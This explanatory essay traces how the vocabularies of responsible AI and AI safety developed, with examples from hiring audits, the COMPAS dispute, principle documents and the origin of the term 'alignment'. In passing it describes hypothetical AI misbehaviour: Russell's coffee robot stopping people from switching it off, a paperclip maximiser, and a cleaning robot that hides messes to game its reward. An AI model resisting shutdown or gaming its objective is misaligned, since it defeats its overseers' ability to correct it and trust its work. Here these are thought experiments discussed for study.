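# How the Vocabularies of Responsible AI and AI Safety Diverged and Then Converged

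## Two communities and their words

"Responsible AI" and "AI safety" are names for two efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People who study discrimination, privacy and accountability mostly use "responsible AI", while people who study how very capable systems might escape human control mostly use "AI safety". The two groups developed separately, with different meeting places and funders, and in 2023 they argued publicly. Governments and companies have since put both vocabularies into the same laws, reports and policies, where a single word often has two meanings.

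Someone who audits hiring software in New York City might read "this model is safe" as a claim about bias. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers there from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio, which *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains as a group's selection rate compared with that of the highest-scoring group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

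The law does not require an employer to act on a bad ratio, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. To this reader, a safe model is roughly one whose published figures, usually drawn from real hiring records, are unlikely to get the employer taken to court. Even that limited assurance depends on the city checking, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

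An alignment researcher would take the same sentence as a claim about what the model is trying to do. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward retells a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but, as Russell puts it, you "can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off. The thought experiment concerns machines that maximise one objective. The researcher wants to know whether a real model has picked up goals with similar consequences, and whether it would act on them once it was capable enough to succeed. Impact ratios don't help answer that question, and a reassuring answer to it wouldn't help the auditor, because a model can do exactly what an employer wants and still reject women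 more often than men.

### Who asks which question

AI ethics is the research community that studies harms AI does to people and groups. It typically asks whom a system already in use is hurting and who is accountable. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace much of the community's momentum to documented harms from algorithms in real use. Its members count and compare, as the hiring auditor does, but they also interview affected people and involve them in designing systems, and Bo and colleagues find such methods better established in AI ethics than in AI safety.

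The responsible AI community has two main conferences: FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates both to 2018. Many of the people who publish there work at universities, and others work for advocacy groups, audit firms or the responsible AI teams of large companies. Their money comes from academic salaries, public research grants, foundations and corporate budgets.

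For alignment researchers, the typical question in AI safety is how people can keep control of systems that may come to outdo them at most tasks. Some of the work is pure argument, as in the coffee-robot example, about what a capable system would have reason to do given a goal. Much of it is experimental: researchers test whether existing models can help with something dangerous, or trace the computations inside a model to see how it reached an answer. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level also matter because they affect which problems look urgent.

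Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety. Researchers post preprints, and some publish first on LessWrong, a web forum of the "rationalist" community (people with a shared interest in reasoning better), or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, attributes this partly to speed, because someone who expects human-level AI within two years does not want to spend months waiting for reviewers. The article argues that ideas get less scrutiny from outsiders as a result.

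The employers are AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Many of the non-profits depend on donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the best known of these donors. According to Transformer's figures, it gave more than $205 million to groups working on "transformative AI", including universities, in roughly the two years from January 2024. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

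### What the main terms mean

Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, such as a biased rejection or a leaked medical record. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any very large-scale harm, including harm from which humanity would recover. Lawmakers often define it by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. These definitions don't require present harms to be small or future harms to be catastrophic, though people tend to make both associations.

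"AI safety" in the narrow sense means work against catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, and in the broad sense it means work against any harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), defines the broad sense precisely. It counts a research project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The hiring auditor therefore works in AI safety in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

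Even in the broad sense, AI safety does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some questions about AI have little to do with reducing harm. Examples include who has the right to exercise power through an algorithm, and whether a rejected applicant deserves an explanation even if it prevents no future mistake.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead restricts safety to *unintended* harm and assigns deliberate attacks to security. The paper notes that influential documents often use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI, citing the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers. A reader who knows only that an author means "safety broadly" therefore can't tell whether the term covers fraud or hacking.

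Ward describes alignment as the problem of getting machines "to want to do what we want them to do", which leaves open who "we" are. Intent alignment means that a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Value alignment means that it pursues what is good by some set of values, so someone has to decide whose values to use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that writers use "alignment" both for fit with a particular user and for fit with the values of society at large. The difference matters in the hiring case. If an employer would rather not hire women, a tool that learns this preference and acts on it is well aligned with the employer's intent, even though it discriminates against women.

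"Responsible AI" is harder to define, because people use it both for one of the two sides and for the whole. In the narrow sense it means building and using AI fairly, accountably and lawfully, which is close to AI ethics. A literature review, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found authors using the phrase interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, use it to cover both ethics and safety. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) also use it broadly in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, where it includes both fairness and work to stop models misinterpreting their goals. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a "Responsible AI research community" that had split into an ethics camp and a safety camp by 2023. This usage makes alignment researchers members of the responsible AI community, which many of them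 would not expect. When a text doesn't define the phrase, readers have to judge its meaning from the examples. If these are all about bias, privacy and compliance, the author probably means the narrow sense.

### Some ideas from sociology and philosophy

Disputes over words like these are common wherever experts compete for attention, and scholars who study science have useful names for what goes on.

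*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on epistemic communities, defines one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Haas's examples include the experts who advised governments on the ozone layer. Politicians could not assess the threat themselves, so the people who could explain it gained influence over how states understood their interests.

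In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into an AI safety epistemic community, held together by forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their definition is looser than Haas's, requiring only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and AI ethics seems to meet it too. The two communities differ most obviously in their standards of evidence. A hiring auditor wants records of what a tool did to real applicants, while an alignment researcher will take seriously an argument about a machine that nobody has built yet.

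Boundary work is a community's effort to settle who and what belongs to its field. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term for the way scientists describe science to the public to distinguish it from its rivals. His first case is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted public money and standing for science at a time when the clergy had authority and engineers had practical successes. Tyndall challenged the clergy by backing a proposal, never carried out, to have the whole nation pray for the patients of one hospital and compare the death rates before and after. He needed a different argument against the engineers, because they had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from theory. Gieryn finds more generally that scientists present science as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending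 on which description best justifies their claim in the dispute at hand.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list some similar stakes in AI: who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues bring status, and which problems seem worth funding. A definition of AI safety that leaves out bias may be a sincere attempt at clarity, but it also determines who gets invited when a government convenes "AI safety experts".

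A boundary object does nearly the opposite, letting groups cooperate without erasing the line between them. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, drawing on the early history of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and habitat. He depended on amateur collectors, a wealthy patron, university administrators and hired hands, who had their own reasons for taking part. They could all work with the same things, such as a bird species or a map of California, without agreeing on why these mattered. A boundary object is flexible enough to suit each group's needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise it. Star and Griesemer add that its structure is loose when groups share it and tight when one group uses it alone.

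A term can work in this way. An auditor and an alignment researcher can both sign a joint declaration that uses "safe" loosely, while each uses the word more strictly in their own work. But a term needs more than vagueness to be a boundary object. The museum's shared objects gave every group the information it needed for its own work. Whether "AI safety" does the same for both communities, or just hides a disagreement, has to be checked case by case.

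The last distinction, between stated and operative definitions, comes from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Suppose conference organisers say they welcome work on any harm from AI, but reject every paper on biased hiring tools. Their operative definition of AI safety is narrower than their stated one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who call the stated definition "manifest", argue that the field is in roughly this position. Many AI safety researchers would agree that their subject is harm from AI in general, yet they often treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to it. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than it could be. The evidence that the field has narrowed to catastrophic risk comes mostly from mission statements, introductions and definitions in papers, which are also stated accounts of the field. Records of grants, hires and accepted papers would better show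 the operative definition.

### People and meanings outside the two camps

The picture of two camps is a simplification. Researchers, including Roytburg and Miller in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), have measured a real gap in the published literature, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the choice between the two a false binary. Many people belong to both camps or to neither. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in 2026, they dropped the two labels because some disciplines fall outside both, and asked people for their main area instead. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers, 26 were sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 worked in governance and 10 did normative work such as moral philosophy. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety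 and ethics together, so their survey is poor evidence of how common mixed careers are. *Measuring the Machine* notes that some people count alignment as a third camp, while others file it under ethics or under safety.

Two other professions were using the word "safety" before either camp made it a slogan. Safety engineers work on systems such as aircraft controls and, more recently, self-driving cars. They identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. In the branch Ward describes, which deals with autonomous machines, engineers set safety requirements for a particular system and then gather evidence that it meets them. To such an engineer, the claim "this model is safe" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the use, the surroundings or the requirements. Some authors would like to treat all of AI safety as a branch of this discipline. Harding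 and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude research that uses no engineering methods, such as theoretical work on the goals of future machines and proposals for licensing large models.

The other profession is "trust and safety", the internet industry's name for protecting users from abuse. It covers content moderation, platform rules and investigations, and deals with scams, harassment, violent extremism and the sexual exploitation of children. Kelley and colleagues describe its traditional method as reactive. Staff removed content that users had flagged, or answered legal requests after the harm had happened, and have only more recently tried to design safety into a product from the start. They worry chiefly about harm from other people, whereas auditors worry about a biased tool and alignment researchers about one that doesn't behave as intended. A moderator told that a model is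 safe would probably assume that it refuses to write the scam messages her team would otherwise have to remove.

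## Separate origins, 2000 to 2016

Engineers and content moderators already used the word "safety" when a few writers began to worry about machines smarter than people. Those writers first used the word "friendly" instead.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first planned to build advanced AI itself, because a safe one could do enormous good. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the institute's thinking to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Yudkowsky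 thought the first AI to improve itself in this way might gain almost absolute physical power over the world, and the outcome would then depend on what it chose to do.

A Friendly AI, in Yudkowsky's sense, is generally benevolent, and its actions on the whole benefit humanity. Its designers would make becoming friendlier its main goal, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it gathered evidence. Yudkowsky later proposed that it should serve people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden et al. point out that he didn't settle how much agreement this would take. At some point the institute stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden et al. can't date the change exactly.

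The best-known example of an "unfriendly" AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can never be certain of its count and so has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting. "Unfriendly" is an odd word for such a machine, because it isn't hostile to people. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, quotes a reader who remembers that Yudkowsky switched to "aligned" because the everyday meaning of "friendly" confused people.

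According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the institute replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014. The drafts had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before "aligned" became the name of the problem.

Accounts conflict over who suggested the term "alignment." Bensinger recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Someone else remembers Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the "value alignment problem" and that "alignment" came from there. But when a host asked Russell at an event, he said that he had not coined the name. These accounts could all be roughly true, since Russell may have passed on a phrase that he did not think he had invented. The drafts show only when MIRI changed its wording, and accounts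 of who suggested the change rely on memory.

MIRI left out "value" on purpose because, Bensinger says, it didn't want people to mistake value learning, in which a machine works out what people care about, for the whole problem. The shorter name doesn't specify what the machine should be aligned with, which mattered more once chatbot developers took up the word.

The Language Log post also points to an older use of the word. In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt described "aligning actions", such as apologies and disclaimers, that people use to close the gap between what they have done and what their culture expects. The post suggests that AI researchers mean exactly this by alignment, but the resemblance seems looser, because an apology comes after a lapse and alignment researchers want to prevent one. The post reports no sign that Yudkowsky knew of the earlier usage.

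### What counted as safety in 2015 and 2016

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these worries to a wide audience. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. On 11 January it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which calls for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do" but never uses the word "safety". Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed it, as did leading machine learning researchers such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

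The attached research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title, is very broad. It begins with jobs, including how automation could widen income gaps along lines of race, class and gender. Its section on law and ethics covers who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how AI surveillance affects privacy. The agenda has no heading for discrimination by algorithms.

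The agenda then turns to engineering, including the problem that a system can meet its formal requirements and still behave badly. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might dump its container and collect the same dirt again, because its designers rewarded collecting dirt when they wanted a clean floor. The agenda ends with human-level AI. Russell and colleagues justify some research on it by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down.

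Other people immediately supplied the missing word, "safety". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, said that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed. The safety researchers it named were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director. Stop Killer Robots reports that four days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants and said he had signed because "AI safety is important".

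*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did more than any other paper to give the phrase "AI safety" a technical meaning. It equates AI safety with preventing accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

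| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores everything outside the task | Knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose | Covers up messes so that it can't see them |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check the system's work often enough | Has to tell rubbish from lost phones with few chances to ask |
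| Safe exploration | The system does damage while trying things out | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

In the first two cases, the designers have written down the wrong objective. In the third, they know what they want but lack the resources to check for it often. In the last two, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong.

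The discussion of side effects illustrates the style. An obvious fix is to penalise a robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then resist changes that people make. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing might work better, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalise influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. Researchers could test all of these ideas on existing systems, and none requires a view about superintelligence.

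Amodei and colleagues list fairness, privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy as "related problems". They call research on these topics urgent and expect it to overlap with their own. On fairness, they ask only how to make sure machine learning systems don't discriminate, and they cite six references, including a paper on hiring algorithms.

It arguably overlaps more than the list implies. In an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a screening tool trained on the CVs of mostly white men from Ivy League universities. If the tool rejects good candidates who don't fit that description, and its makers didn't intend this, the harm meets the paper's definition of an accident because it is unintended and results from badly chosen training data. But the definition assumes that the designers had an acceptable goal, so it doesn't cover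 an employer who wants to discriminate or disagreement about what fair treatment would be.

### Krueger's account of "AI safety"

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal and a member of the safety community, thinks this broad, practical framing was meant to make concern about extinction more respectable. In his view, people with that concern adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and included ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. He gave detailed feedback on the paper, according to its acknowledgements.

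Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Separately, Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalls that researchers at four White House symposia on AI that summer often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The paper *Concrete Problems* also kept some distance from its predecessors. Olah (2016), who co-wrote it, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and the paper itself lists MIRI and Bostrom's institute under "futurist community". This looks like boundary work of the kind Gieryn described.

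Motive is harder to establish. Amodei and colleagues say that talk of extreme scenarios can become imprecise, and that experiments on current systems should help with both short-term and long-term risks. Those are good scientific reasons, but a researcher who wanted respectability could have given the same ones, so the text doesn't show whether respectability or results mattered more.

Krueger's date also needs some adjustment. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had put "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in the title of a paper by 2013, and the Cambridge notice of January 2015 used "AI safety researchers" as though readers would know who they were. People worried about superintelligence already used the term, and *Concrete Problems* opened it to machine learning researchers who did not share that worry.

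The narrow meaning of "AI safety" still survived. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that the field focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It names *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper, although Amodei and colleagues had said that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios.

Krueger adds that people later popularised "existential safety" to reverse the dilution. He was one of them, as he and Andrew Critch put the phrase in the title of a long research agenda in 2020. By 2023 Burden et al. were using "AI existential safety" as the name of the whole field and applying it retrospectively to Yudkowsky's writing from the 2000s. Krueger also recalls that when he became a research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, his fellow director Yarin Gal accepted the label "AI safety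 researcher" but not "AI existential safety" researcher. The broader term had therefore brought in people the narrower one would have excluded. "Alignment" was another term that returned to the original concern. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that it had become more popular than "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk.

### Fairness, accountability and transparency

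In December 2014, a few weeks after MIRI settled on "aligned AI", Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) in Montreal, as part of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop became an annual event, and the FAccT conference grew out of it. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already published a study of bias in computer systems in 1996, four years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. This supports Ahmed's remark to Overthink that people worked on bias for many years before a community called itself "AI safety".

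All three words in the workshop's name had a history outside computer science. Fairness has long been a subject of moral philosophy, and American employment law has a numerical test for it. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a hiring test can be unlawful if it excludes far more black applicants than white ones and has no proven connection to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Federal guidelines added a rule of thumb in 1978 that a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. New York's impact ratio uses the same calculation, and the hiring tool with a ratio of 0.75 would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

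Political scientists use "accountability" for a relationship in which someone has to justify their conduct to people who can judge it and impose consequences. "Transparency" was something citizens demanded of governments. Consumer law has a similar idea, and since the 1970s American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Both terms concern what institutions owe people, whereas "friendly" and "aligned" describe a machine. This difference may be why people who used one vocabulary engaged so little with the other at first.

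In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica made the FAT/ML questions famous. It examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. Julia Angwin and her colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool had rated about 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had more often rated white defendants as low risk.

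Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with equal scores went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both sides could be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
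| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Harmless people it flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which is Northpointe's kind of fairness. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged, which is ProPublica's complaint. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The share of harmless people it flags is then

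p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If a tool's flags are correct equally often for two groups, and it misses the same share of true cases in each, its false positive rate must be higher for the group in which true cases are more common, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time.

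Better engineering can reduce the errors, but somebody still has to decide which kind of equality matters more. *Concrete Problems* has no method for answering that question of justice because it assumes designers already know what they want. Some social scientists came to think that even "fairness" was too narrow. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), the sociologist Jenna Burrell recalls that before the pandemic people could frame almost anything as a matter of fairness, by which they usually meant distributing some resource. She was more worried that automated decisions were replacing people's ability to determine their own lives, an objection that would apply to COMPAS even if it were perfectly even-handed.

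### How the safety community spreads its ideas

FAT/ML grew inside existing institutions, such as academic conferences, and a newsroom made its questions famous. The people around MIRI had to build more of their own institutions. Ahmed and colleagues, who describe the safety community as an epistemic community, started their research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field generously through his FTX Future Fund. They studied how the community spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prizes.

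Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and, hoping to reduce the risks from AI, takes a job building language models. Ahmed told Overthink that real recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they read the same few books.

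Outsiders also received money. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX grants to get out of a term's teaching and treated the money like any other grant, without asking about the project behind it. She also reported forum posts that advised people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field, and worried that readers would take their views for the consensus.

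The study describes the community in 2022 and is a weaker guide to the years before 2016. It also comes from the AI ethics side. Ahmed has worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, places herself in the AI ethics community. The observations may still be right, but this perspective makes comparison difficult, because academic fields of all kinds recruit students, court journalists and depend on a few funders.

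No study like Ahmed's seems to exist for the ethics community. The closest may be Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. Widder finds that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on the authority of numbers and automation, while work based on people's lived experience struggled to gain it. *Concrete Problems* had won over machine learning researchers in a similar way, by turning worries about the future into experiments. But Widder studied what counts as legitimate ethics work, so research is still needed on who funds the ethics community, how it recruits and how its ideas reach governments.

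## How responsible AI became a language of compliance, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, most of the people who publicly criticized unfair algorithms were academics, campaigners and reporters. By the end of 2023, companies were using these critics' terms in routine work, and could appoint a head of responsible AI, commission a fairness audit and apply for a certificate in managing AI. The terms first reached companies and governments in lists of principles, which Bo and colleagues see as a response to documented harms.

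### The wave of principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference two years earlier, held another at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. The section on ethics and values begins with "Safety" and includes headings such as "Responsibility" and "Value Alignment", but has none for fairness. The last section, on the longer term, calls for planning against risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", as New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* reported.

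The University of Montreal began with different concerns. That November it presented a first draft of a declaration built around seven values, which a public consultation expanded to ten, according to the Montreal Declaration website. The finished *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has principles on equity, solidarity and democratic participation but none headed "safety"; the closest is the eighth, "caution". The principles were meant as a basis for new rules and laws, according to an article on Robohub, so at least some of the people who popularised "responsible AI" wanted it to become a language of regulation.

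Microsoft published six AI principles in January 2018. Google followed in June, after thousands of its employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It set itself seven objectives and promised not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, a promise it dropped in February 2025.

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust and set out seven requirements for it. A month later 42 countries adopted five principles drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. By then safety, fairness and accountability usually appeared together in such documents.

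| Document | Closest heading to safety | Closest heading to fairness | Closest heading to accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | Safety | None | Responsibility |
| Montreal, 2018 | Caution | Equity | Responsibility |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Reliability and safety | Fairness | Accountability |
| Google, 2018 | Be built and tested for safety | Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias | Be accountable to people |
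| European Commission group, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accountability |
| OECD, 2019 | Robustness, security and safety | Human-centred values and fairness | Accountability |

In most of these lists, "safety" means roughly what a safety engineer means by it. Under that heading, the European group asked for accuracy, resistance to attack and a fallback plan, but said little about machines that resist being switched off.

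### What 84 guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether all these documents agreed. The journal version, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, describes a scoping review, a method for mapping a body of writing. The researchers searched for principles and guidelines issued by organisations and excluded laws and academic papers. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document qualified if it referred explicitly to AI, expressed a moral preference for some course of action, and was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers then labelled the contents by hand and grouped the labels into themes.

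"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" (2019) covers 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies wrote 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued any on its own.

Jobin and colleagues found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity came last with 6. Safety was not a separate principle but one of several labels grouped under non-maleficence, alongside "security", "harm" and "precaution". A document that mentioned only security would also count toward the 60, so the number that mentioned safety itself could be lower.

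The 84 documents included the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter as well as a statement of principles from FAT/ML, so both communities were represented. But where the documents explained harm, they mostly described it as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. Aligning AI with human values appeared only as one way of promoting good.

Four of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed had "responsible AI" in their titles, and two of those came from the consultancies PwC and Accenture. Jobin and colleagues found the phrase throughout the documents, but few of them defined responsibility or accountability. Some assigned responsibility to developers, and others to designers, institutions or the whole industry.

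Organisations that shared a principle also proposed different ways to meet it. For transparency, companies mostly proposed technical fixes, while data protection offices and non-profits proposed audits. Companies wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness or bias, possibly because people can sue over discrimination.

Other reviews found much the same. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, which covers 112 documents from 25 countries, stresses differences between the three sectors. A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) extended the count to 116 and found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement about practice. In a smaller comparison, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), 17 guidelines called for fairness but only 4 called for certifying AI products. By 2019, hardly anyone had said how to check compliance with the principles that almost everyone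 had accepted.

### How "fairness" becomes a procedure

Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe applied responsible AI as translating high-level principles into technical safeguards. The clearest example is employment law, where something similar had been happening for forty years.

Suppose a company uses software to decide which applicants to interview, and the software picks 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. Fairness could mean many things here, so someone has to choose a metric. American regulators compare selection rates, which are 30% for men and 21% for women, a ratio of 0.70.

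The metric then needs a threshold, in this case the four-fifths rule from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies issued. The software's ratio is 0.70, below the rule's threshold of 0.80. Three more interviews for women would raise it to 24 / 30, or exactly 0.80.

The rule leaves room for judgement. If the software were equally likely to pick a man or a woman, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. The guidelines allow for differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant, so this employer's gap might be excused. With 2,000 men, 1,000 women and the same selection rates, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Even a ratio above 0.80 can count against an employer if the gap is significant both statistically and in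 practice.

The employer has to keep records of the tool's effects by sex, race and ethnic group. If it hasn't, the agencies may in some cases infer adverse impact from the missing records. An employer that wants to keep a tool with adverse impact normally needs a validity study, for instance one showing that people with high scores go on to do the job better. It should also look for an equally valid tool that excludes fewer women.

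A manager or company lawyer then has to read the study and decide whether to keep, change or drop the software. Finally, an outsider audits the result, either a federal agency that asks for the records or, in New York City, the independent auditor required by city law.

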